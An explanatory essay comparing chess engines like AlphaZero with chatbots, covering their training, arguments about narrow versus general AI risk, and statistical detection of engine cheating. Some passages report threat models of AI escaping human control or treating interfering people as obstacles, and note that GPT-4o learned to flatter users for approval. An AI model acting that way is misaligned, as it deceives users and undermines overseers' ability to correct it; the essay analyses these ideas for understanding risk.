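# Do game engines such as AlphaZero and chatbots differ in their social risks?

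## How a game engine and a chatbot work

AlphaZero is a program from the London company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. Do the two differ in the risks they pose to society, and if so, is it because AlphaZero can only play board games?

A game engine is a program that takes a position in a game and returns a move or an evaluation, a number that shows which side stands better. It is the usual example of a narrow system, which can perform only one task or a few closely related ones. The model behind a chatbot is the usual example of a general-purpose model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The difference between narrow and general-purpose systems is one of degree. *AlphaViT* (2024) presents an AlphaZero-like program that handles several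 board games and board sizes, but the program is still narrow because it can only play board games.

### From a position to a move

Engines before AlphaZero had two parts, a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and notes that it was also used in Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote the evaluation functions in these programs by hand. That worked badly in Go, where the best programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years. Then, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, four games to one.

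AlphaGo first learned from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. AlphaZero followed within months and left out the features of AlphaGo Zero that only suit Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero to three games.

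At its centre is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. In symbols:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, θ stands for the parameters, p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

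In chess, the input s is a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Fourteen grids describe each of the last eight positions. Twelve of these show where each side's pieces stand, with one grid for each kind of piece, and two record repetitions. The remaining seven grids in the stack give the colour to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The output p covers 4,672 conceivable moves, each defined by the square the piece starts from and how it moves. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

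On its own, the network plays reasonable moves but no better. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 3,055 Elo points in Go when it used only its network, and at 5,185 when it also used search. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means roughly a 75% chance of winning.

AlphaZero's search goes by the name Monte Carlo tree search. It consists of many short simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a path through positions that the program has already examined until it arrives at a new one. The network evaluates that new position, and the program carries the value v back along the path and updates the averages on the way. At every step of the path it takes the move a with the highest value of

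Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c_puct × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and the sum under the root is the total of these visits over all moves b. Q(s,a) is the average value from those simulations. P(s,a) is the prior probability, which the network assigned to the move when it first evaluated the position. The constant c_puct sets how much weight exploration gets; according to *AlphaViT*, the original AlphaZero increases it slowly as the search goes on. Q therefore favours moves that have turned out well, while U adds a bonus for exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, within U, the prior probability pulls the search toward promising moves and the visit count pushes it toward untried ones.

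In an example with invented numbers, White has three legal moves: a capture, a quiet move and a sacrifice. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c_puct is 1. All values are from White's side, whereas the real program flips the sign at each turn so that each player picks the move that is best for that player. Before the first simulation, no move has any visits and all three scores are zero. We assume the program breaks this tie by trying the capture, which has the highest probability.

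| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Score of sacrifice | Move followed | Value brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capture | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Capture | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Quiet move | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | Quiet move | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Quiet move | +0.4 |

In the second simulation the capture scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.50, again the highest score. The search now goes one move deeper, to a strong reply by Black, and returns a value of −0.4, which lowers the capture's average to −0.1. For the third simulation the capture scores −0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.18, while the quiet move, still unvisited, scores 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. The search switches to the quiet move and stays with it because the values it finds there are good. The sacrifice's score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 without any visits, and a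 longer search would eventually try it.

After five simulations, the quiet move has three visits, the capture two and the sacrifice none. In a match, the program plays the most visited move, so here it would play the quiet one. The network had initially rated the capture twice as high as the quiet move, but the short search reversed their order.

### Learning from self-play

The same visit counts are what AlphaZero learns from. Divided by their total they form a list π, in the example (0.4, 0.6, 0). Since π usually contains better moves than the network's own p, it can serve as a target for p. The program plays both sides of a game in this way, choosing moves in proportion to π and adding some random noise so that it also tries unlikely ones. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts θ to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

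l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives high probability to the moves that the search favoured. The dot means multiplying each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p and adding the products. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c. It keeps the parameters from growing large and the network from fitting chance patterns in its data.

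Suppose the network estimated v = 0.1 in the example and White went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is −(0.4 × log 0.6 + 0.6 × log 0.3), about 0.93, and it would fall to 0.67 if p matched π exactly. Training therefore moves probability from the capture to the quiet move and raises the estimate for White. The next search starts from a better first guess and explores promising moves more deeply, so its visit counts make a better training target. Training begins with random parameters and random play, and uses no human games.

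### The results of 2017 and 2018

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using the same algorithm and nearly the same settings. Each training run had 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions. Five thousand first-generation TPUs, Google's specialised chips, generated the games, and 64 second-generation TPUs did the training. Chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, and AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, after about four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

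The match conditions in that preprint were somewhat odd for a championship-level engine, with a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for Stockfish's table of positions. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* a year later by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported a longer match on better terms. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it did in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Some of the training figures also changed, with 16 second-generation TPUs instead of 64, and 13 days for Go instead of 34 hours.

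AlphaZero's second match against Stockfish is the more reliable one, and it shows a smaller margin. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 64% in 2017 and a little over 57% in 2018, which by the usual Elo formula is a lead of about 100 points and then about 50. More notable is that AlphaZero searched far less than Stockfish, because its network guided the search. It examined some 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

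DeepMind called this a general-purpose algorithm. Its training procedure could be reused for different games, but each game needed its own trained network. A chess network reads 8×8 grids and outputs chess moves, so it cannot take a 19×19 Go board as input. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *AlphaZero*, a summary for the public, that systems highly skilled at one thing often fail when the task changes even slightly. AlphaZero is thus a fairly general method that produces narrow programs, so other uses of the method do not show what a chess engine can do.

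### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

DeepMind published the method but did not release the trained networks. Volunteers rebuilt the program as Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which anyone can download. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the program is open source, and many contributors' computers share the training work that DeepMind ran on thousands of its own chips. Leela's documentation says its network is largely modelled on those of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

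Stockfish's developers kept their search method, alpha-beta, which skips any line of play provably worse than one already found, but replaced the hand-written evaluation of positions with a small neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the change in August 2020. In a test of 60,000 games against the old evaluation, the new one won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The developers had trained the network on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions after a moderately deep search. This resembles AlphaZero's training, in which a network also learns to estimate quickly what a search would find slowly.

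Stockfish 12, the first release to use the network by default, still ran on ordinary processors, with no special chip. The Leela team later helped train the network, and Stockfish's developers put version 14 at least 400 Elo points above Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016. The test conditions differ, so that figure should not be compared directly with AlphaZero's 50-point lead over the Stockfish of its day, but Stockfish has fairly clearly surpassed AlphaZero's chess results since then. Stockfish 19, which is free to download, gained up to 44 points over the previous version.

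### From text prediction to a chatbot

A chatbot also starts from a neural network, called a language model, that turns an input into a list of probabilities. The input is text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The output is the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more. After "the bishop moves along the", a language model might give "diagonal" 0.7 and "board" 0.1. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

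The first stage of training, pretraining, runs this prediction over an enormous body of writing: web pages, books, articles, computer code. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

l = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next, added up over the text. If "diagonal" was the right word and had 0.7, it contributes 0.36. Had the model given it 0.01, the contribution would be 4.6. This is the same cross-entropy as the middle term of AlphaZero's loss. The only change is in the target. Where AlphaZero has π, the outcome of its own search, the language model has the word that some person wrote.

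To predict the next word in a chemistry textbook, a court ruling or an angry letter, a chatbot's network has to learn something about chemistry, law and anger. No one decides in advance which subjects it will cover. Its knowledge is patchy, and it also learns the errors in its sources.

A pretrained model continues texts. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, since lists of questions exist on the web. Developers turn it into a chatbot by further training, beginning with examples of good answers that people have written or selected. After that comes human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits these choices. Under the standard formula the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

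1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance for the first. It is the curve behind Elo ratings, with answers in place of players. The developers then apply reinforcement learning, training that makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the parameters toward whatever scored well. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because otherwise it tends to drift into peculiar texts that the reward model overrates.

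Raters are slow and can be wrong, and some tasks do not need them. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same problem several times, earning a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. If three of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.375. Training then makes the correct attempts, which scored 0.625 above average, more likely, and the wrong ones, which scored 0.375 below, less likely. Models trained this way are called reasoning models because they write out long stretches of working before they answer.

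A chatbot most resembles AlphaZero in this last stage, because both programs learn from their own attempts, which are scored by a fixed rule. But the rules of chess define every possible position and decide the result of every game, so AlphaZero can always generate more practice by playing itself. For a language model, someone has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and no checker exists for much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a letter is tactful or a plan is wise.

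Many chatbots can also use tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code, and the software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. When the model repeats this many times to carry out a task, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one, the system is called an agent. The network still only produces tokens, but the software uses some of them to run programs or send messages.

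### The two side by side

| | AlphaZero-style engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Its own games, generated from the rules | Human writing, human ratings, tasks with checkable answers |
| Input | A position in one game | Any text, and often images and files |
| Output | A move and an expected result | Any text, including code and instructions to other software |
| Knowledge of the world | One game | Whatever the training text conveyed, errors included |

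Of the two sources of training data in the first row, self-play is the better one for learning to play a game. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in a large collection of human Go games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program could beat it after less than a day of training. Human data gives a program breadth and some information about people, but a program can become skilled without it when the rules are complete and the computer can play millions of games.

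What a system's output can represent also matters more than the size of its output layer. AlphaZero chooses among 4,672 moves and a language model among perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, but this is a difference of degree, and both can produce an astronomical number of sequences. A string of chess moves always describes a chess game, while a string of tokens can be a chess game, a recipe, a threat or a working program. AlphaZero also cannot play an illegal move, because the program removes such moves before it chooses. A language model that writes out a chess move has no built-in filter of that kind.

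According to the preprint, the only knowledge of the world that Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero was the rules, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. Its 119 input grids cannot represent the opponent's name, the prize money or the reason for the game. A chatbot can receive all of these as input, and its training text contains many cases where they mattered.

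Game engines and chatbots can use the same type of neural network, although their designs differed in 2017. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that builds a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of squares. Language models use transformers, in which every token can draw directly on every other token, with weights that the network computes afresh for each input. This process, called attention, suits chess rather well because a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite corner. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Leela's developers switched to transformers in 2022.

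*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) adapts the transformer to chess by replacing the tokens of a sentence with the 64 squares of the board. Closeness matters a lot in language but is of little use on a chessboard, so the network learns a separate relation for each relative position of two squares. In the trained network, most attention units had specialised in the movement of a particular piece. For example, one linked squares a bishop's move apart, and another linked squares a knight's move apart. The largest model has 243 million parameters and learned from 500 million self-play games. Playing its top-ranked move without any search, it reached an Elo rating of 2,347, compared with 1,620 for AlphaZero's network under the same restriction. *Chessformer*, a later paper on this line of design, reports a gain of more than 100 Elo points for the full Leela engine.

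Game engines can resemble language models even in size. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. But Leela's network takes in the whole board at once and gives its answer in one pass, while a language model produces text token by token. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the network's two outputs, one for the moves and one for the result of the game. Its training still follows AlphaZero's method of self-play with search.

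Game engines use search and the basic language model does not, but a strong engine can play well without searching during the game. The Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) plays at grandmaster level on its first guess alone, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. Engines and chatbots are also both trained with reinforcement learning. A transformer trained on chess positions produces chess moves, while one trained on human writing produces writing on any subject. Any difference in their risks has to come from this training material or from what people do with the results.

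## The argument that a narrow engine is harmless

Many people think a chess engine is harmless because it can do nothing but play chess. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A game engine can only output moves and evaluations.
2. Moves affect only the game.
3. The engine has no model of people or of the world outside the game.
4. So a malicious user cannot do harm with it, and it cannot do harm by itself.

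AlphaZero fits the description fairly well, since its network receives only the state of the game and returns only move probabilities and an evaluation. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the program turns the board around when Black is to move, so the network always receives the position from the perspective of the player to move. The argument's weakest premise is that moves affect only the game, because a player who secretly gets moves from an engine can win prize money.

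None of the argument's premises holds for a chatbot. It can write any text, including code. People act on its answers, and when it has tools, its output also reaches other software. Much of its training text is about people. The conclusion that the system is harmless is also false for chatbots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), criminals have used AI-generated content to deceive and defraud, and general-purpose systems have produced harmful outputs through errors and unexpected behaviour. The report classifies these as misuse and malfunction, and adds a third category, systemic risks, which come from widespread use.

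The argument leaves out systemic risks. An AI system can put people out of work without a malicious user or a fault in the program, so the conclusion would not cover this harm even if every premise were true. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) rates types of AI system against nine kinds of harm. It links chatbots built on language models strongly to all nine. Three of the harms largely don't apply to task-specific AI: loss of user autonomy, damage to relationships, and new forms of abuse such as deepfakes. The other six, which include loss of skills, loss of jobs and environmental damage, still apply in part. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the paper's examples of task-specific AI are a protein-structure program and a weather model, so they are limited evidence about chess engines. But they suggest that a narrow system can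 harm society without anyone misusing it.

The premises also address different risks. The risk from a malicious user depends on what the program's outputs can be used for, and the program doesn't need to understand people to be dangerous in this way, any more than a poison does. The lack of a world model matters more to the risk of the engine acting by itself, because a program that cannot represent an off switch cannot plan to stop people from using it. But a program can do damage without any plan. For example, a program that controls a dam's floodgates could drown people downstream even if it had no model of them.

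### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) contains the fullest published version of the argument. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to prevent the most powerful kinds of AI, so he needs a way to tell which systems are acceptable.

Aguirre defines narrow AI partly by its predictability. People know in advance which domain a narrow system covers and what sort of thing it does there, so only its particular results can surprise them. Everyone can predict that a top chess program will play chess, even though nobody can predict all its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. With a general-purpose model, the domains and the behaviour can be surprising too. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text and got many abilities they had not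 intended. The premise about outputs is better stated in terms of this predictability, because it then holds even if the engine is far stronger than any human and nobody understands how it chooses its moves.

The essay then describes AI systems by three properties:

- Autonomy is independence of action.
- Generality is breadth of scope, the range of tasks a system can handle.
- Intelligence is competence at those tasks.

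Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Only humans currently combine all three properties, and a machine that did so could replace people outright and might escape their control. Systems with two of the properties have wider uses than systems with one, but they carry more risk and need serious management. Systems with only one are the least problematic. Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model, which is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo, which is "capable but narrow and very controllable".

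A system can be easy to control without having low autonomy. AlphaGo chooses every move in a game without help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put its autonomy at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, one level above ChatGPT-3.5 and the same level as a later chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo is easy to control mainly because people start and stop the games and its moves affect only the board.

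Aguirre adds that a tool is not inherently unsafe, but that doesn't make it safe. The essay compares a chainsaw, which can cut off a leg but stops when its user switches it off, with a pet tiger, which acts for itself. AlphaGo is like the chainsaw but far less dangerous, because its field is Go. The three properties don't measure how dangerous a field is, so an equally capable, narrow and controllable program would get the same rating in any other field.

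Aguirre comes close to conceding this in a footnote to the essay. The proposed regulation would mostly depend on general capability, but the footnote adds that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". Such a system looks just like AlphaGo on the three properties and differs from it only in subject.

Others have stated the argument without this exception. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), two risks of advanced general-purpose AI "do not attach to narrow AI systems": loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a rule for sorting laws rather than an experimental finding. It is plausible for loss of control, but for weapons it conflicts with Aguirre's virology example and with the existence of narrow programs that can propose toxic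 molecules.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, adopts Aguirre's three properties and gives more examples. The protein-structure program AlphaFold has only intelligence and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, and both are easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the agenda rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because its generality is low. That rating seems right, since loss of control here means AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. But even narrow cars could do serious harm, since a software fault in a large fleet could kill many people.

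The boundaries between the properties are also less firm than the scheme suggests. Aguirre notes that pushing one very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive. The essay's table lists chess programs as narrow but MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, as general-purpose. MuZero's training method is general, like AlphaZero's, but each trained network is not. Aguirre seems to rate the finished program in the chess entry and the training method in the MuZero entry.

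Developers can also try to make a general model narrower after training. The Singapore agenda describes algorithms that suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological hazards. These algorithms work to some degree, but they also block some legitimate uses, and making the suppression robust has remained difficult. AlphaZero doesn't need them, because it never learned about dangerous subjects.

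### The size of an output

If an engine can only output moves, the information in each output is limited. A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. AlphaZero's chess network scores 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares, and the kinds differ in direction, distance or the piece a pawn promotes to. This gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 encoded moves, so each move can carry at most log₂ 4,672, or about 12.2 bits.

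A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits per token. A 500-token answer can therefore carry up to about 8,300 bits, some 680 times as many as a chess move.

Both figures are upper limits. Many of the 4,672 encoded moves would leave the board. The chess network in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) scores only 1,858 moves, or 10.9 bits, for the same game. AlphaZero also chooses only among legal moves, and White has just 20 of these, or 4.3 bits, at the start of a game. Similarly, most tokens make no sense at a given point in a text. If a chatbot had on average eight equally likely tokens to choose from, a 500-token answer would carry 1,500 bits.

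In *Chess bots do not have goals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that verifying the safety of a system with very few outputs is trivial, because one can generate them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous. This is feasible for AlphaZero's 4,672 possible chess moves. A chatbot has 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, possible 500-token answers, which are too many to check one by one.

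But the number of bits does not tell us how much harm an output can do:

| Output | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fire or hold fire | 2 | 1 |
| Move in Go | 362 | 8.5 |
| Move in chess | 4,672 | 12.2 |
| Four-digit bank card PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Move in shogi | 11,259 | 13.5 |
| 500-token answer | 10²⁵⁰⁰ | 8,300 |

The figures for the three games use the encodings of Silver and colleagues. A shogi move has more bits than a chess move but is no more dangerous. A PIN has a number of bits between the two, and a thief can use it to empty a bank account. The order to fire is the shortest output in the table and potentially the most harmful. A long output can also be harmless. Over 17 chess games of 40 moves each, AlphaZero makes 680 choices, which can hold about as many bits as the chatbot's answer.

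This also limits the proposal to check every output in advance. The proposal works for chess because a move is harmless in every position. A program that controls a valve has only two outputs, open and closed, but whether "open" is safe depends on the current pressure in the pipe. Whoever checks such a program has to consider every situation in which it might give each output, and there can be an enormous number of these even with only two outputs.

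### Whether a chess program has goals

The other half of the conclusion, that an engine cannot do harm by itself, raises the question of whether it has goals. MIRI's *The Problem*, which argues that AI smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction, uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. If the opponent blocks its plan, it switches to another, and it prepares for obstacles many moves ahead. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, and does not attribute desires or emotions to the program. The essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* uses "aim" similarly, saying that a chess program aims for checkmate in the sense that its choices and calculations lead there.

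The post that opens the LessWrong discussion argues against the idea that a chess engine would try to win in the real world. According to the post, an engine gets no reward for winning after training. It doesn't object when an opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes, or look for more games to win. "Trying to win" describes its play well, but so do many other descriptions that differ about what it would do away from the board. Nothing in training favours the one in which it also tries to win in the real world. A network that used some of its capacity to think about the real world would have less left for chess.

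Some of these points are weak. A lack of reward after training is little evidence of how a program chooses, and in every game it plays, AlphaZero's search compares moves by their expected result. The post also claims that an engine has no information that the boards it receives come from the same game, but AlphaZero's input includes the last eight positions.

The point about the world beyond the board is much stronger, and AlphaZero's design supports it. The search scores only legal moves. The 4,672 options don't include distracting the opponent or stopping someone from switching off the computer, so a longer search would never find those actions. The training target also depends only on the game, so nothing that happens afterwards can count for or against a move.

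The MIRI employee, who worked on *The Problem*, agrees that chess programs are safe but gives a different reason. The employee thinks they do pursue a goal and are safe because they have very few possible actions. The chess example was only meant to answer two common objections, that AI will never surpass humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal reliably over a long time. Another participant takes the analogy to mean that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among valid chess moves. The post's writer suspects that many people think even a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation, but the employee has never heard anyone say so.

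The two sides agree about the engine, and much of their dispute is over the word "goal". The writer wants a simple description that predicts what a program does in all circumstances, and "trying to win" doesn't, because the engine never uses ways of winning that lie outside the game. For MIRI, persistence within the game is enough to count as having a goal. The writer complains that *The Problem* never defines "goal", which is a little unfair because it does define goal-oriented behaviour. But that definition refers to changing "the world", which for Stockfish has to mean the board.

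The writer and MIRI disagree about other systems. The writer later argues that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, and predicts that a language model trained to play chess would get good at it without acquiring any general desire to win. MIRI expects a system that can carry out long, difficult tasks in the real world to pursue its objectives stubbornly there and to treat people who interfere as obstacles. Chess engines can't settle this disagreement. They show that a program can work toward one outcome through a long series of choices, but they take no actions outside the game that would show how a goal carries over.

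One participant in the discussion compares AlphaGo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot that learned to win users' approval by flattering them. AlphaGo learns almost nothing about its opponent from the moves on the board, so it has no comparable way to influence a person. Small size is a poor reason to call engines safe. The same participant suggests that AlphaGo, at an estimated 8.2 million parameters, may be too small for a complex picture of the world, but Leela's networks have since passed 100 million parameters and still represent only chess.

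The length of an engine's plans also matters. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman explain why AlphaZero worries people more than a pocket calculator does. It needs no human help, nobody fully understands its inner workings, and it learned through reinforcement learning to accept a short-term loss, such as a sacrificed queen, for a later gain. Barak and Edelman nonetheless argue that systems with only short-term goals cannot, by design, aim to take over the world. They count a goal as short-term if people can judge the finished work, such as a piece of software, on its own merits. An engine fits this definition quite well, because even its longest plan ends with the game, and the rules then determine the result.

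### Narrowness, stakes and connection

The argument that a narrow engine is harmless conflates three explanations. The engine is narrow, meaning it can do only one thing. The stakes are low, because little depends on who wins most games. And the engine has little connection to the world, because its moves usually just appear on a screen. All three are true of an ordinary chess program, so it is hard to tell which one makes it safe. Other systems can help separate them.

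Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and what they call efficacy. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with limited powers gets 1 in a simulated environment, 2 if it affects the world through people and 3 if it acts physically. Each step up in power adds a point.

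| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Narrowness does not explain safety. The self-driving car is narrower than either chatbot, but it has the highest efficacy of the four systems, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat efficacy as the rough guide to how much risk a system poses. The car is only one level more general than AlphaGo, but its efficacy is three levels higher because it moves a heavy vehicle among people.

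Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that these grades are rough. They count AlphaGo's powers as limited because it cannot change the rules of Go. One could just as well say that it has nearly complete control over who wins, which would raise its efficacy to 3, the same as a chatbot that can operate a computer. This odd result would arise because efficacy merges power, stakes and connection into one number, so it is better to vary them one at a time.

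Suppose someone connects a chess engine to a robot arm that moves the pieces. The arm can injure a player who reaches across the board at the wrong moment, even though the network, its 4,672 outputs and the game are unchanged.

A program might read a patient's weight and blood values and show a doctor one of a hundred possible doses. It is as narrow as a chess engine, has far fewer outputs, and also only displays its answer on a screen. But a wrong dose can kill the patient if the doctor trusts it. If the hospital connects the program directly to a drug pump, the doctor loses the chance to catch the mistake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the same contrast between a medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a physician and one that administers treatment through connected devices.

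Narrowness still reduces some risks. A chess network connected to a drug pump would produce nonsense, and it can't write a convincing letter for a fraudster. Anyone assessing an engine therefore needs to consider only one subject, which is not true of a chatbot. Whether that subject is safe depends on the stakes and on what the program's outputs can affect.

Stakes and connection are also easier to change than narrowness. An engine's narrowness comes from its design and trained parameters, so every copy has it, but stakes and connection depend on where people use the program. For example, a player who cheats at a tournament with Stockfish on a hidden phone changes both without changing the program's code.

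## Harm that engines do within games

A player cheats with an engine by entering the current position into a program such as Stockfish and playing the move it returns. Online, the program can run in another window or on a phone, but at an in-person tournament the player needs a hidden device or an accomplice who sends signals. In 2019 FIDE, the International Chess Federation, took away Igors Rausis's grandmaster title, the highest in chess, after he admitted using a phone in the toilet during a tournament.

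A strong player can gain an advantage from an engine without being told which move to play. Chess broadcasts show the engine's evaluation as a bar, which jumps when someone makes a mistake. If an accomplice coughed when the bar jumped after an opponent's move, a grandmaster would know to look for a winning reply. This single bit of information could decide a game with prize money.

### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

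Organisers rarely find the phone a player used to cheat, so much of the evidence comes from the moves. An investigator runs an engine over the player's games and counts how often the player chose the engine's first choice. The investigator leaves out opening moves, which players memorise, and positions with only one sensible move. Strong players often choose the engine's move without help, so the investigator has to compare the count with what is normal for players of the same strength.

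Suppose players with a certain rating pick the engine's first choice half the time, and one of them does so in 120 of 200 positions. The expected number is 100, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around it) of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The z-score, which measures the distance from the expected number in standard deviations, is

z = (120 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 2.8

An honest player would score this high roughly once in 400 attempts. This simple calculation treats all positions as equally hard. A model by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, instead estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to find each move in each position. When the player's move differs from the engine's choice, the model also accounts for how much worse it was. Online sites can also use evidence beyond the moves themselves, such as how long the player thought about each one.

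### Why an accurate test flags innocent players

When few players cheat, a test for cheating can clear nearly every honest player and still flag more honest players than cheats. Suppose a site tests 10,000 players, of whom 50 cheat, and the test catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest players. It would flag 45 cheats and about 100 honest players.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
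| Cheats | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest players | about 100 | about 9,850 | 9,950 |

The chance that a flagged player cheated is

0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31

so about two in three flagged players are innocent. The honest group is 199 times as large as the group of cheats, and even 1% of it outnumbers them.

A stricter threshold flags fewer honest players but misses more cheats. An honest player reaches a z-score of 5 about once in 3.5 million attempts, so a site that used this threshold would flag almost no innocent people among the 10,000. But the player in the first example would then need 136 matches out of 200 to be flagged, and someone who consults an engine twice a game would probably stay far below that. Even a strict threshold also flags some honest players if a site tests enough games. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the largest chess site analysed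 about 20 million games a day in early 2025. A test with a threshold of 5, run separately on both players in every game, would still flag about 11 honest performances a day.

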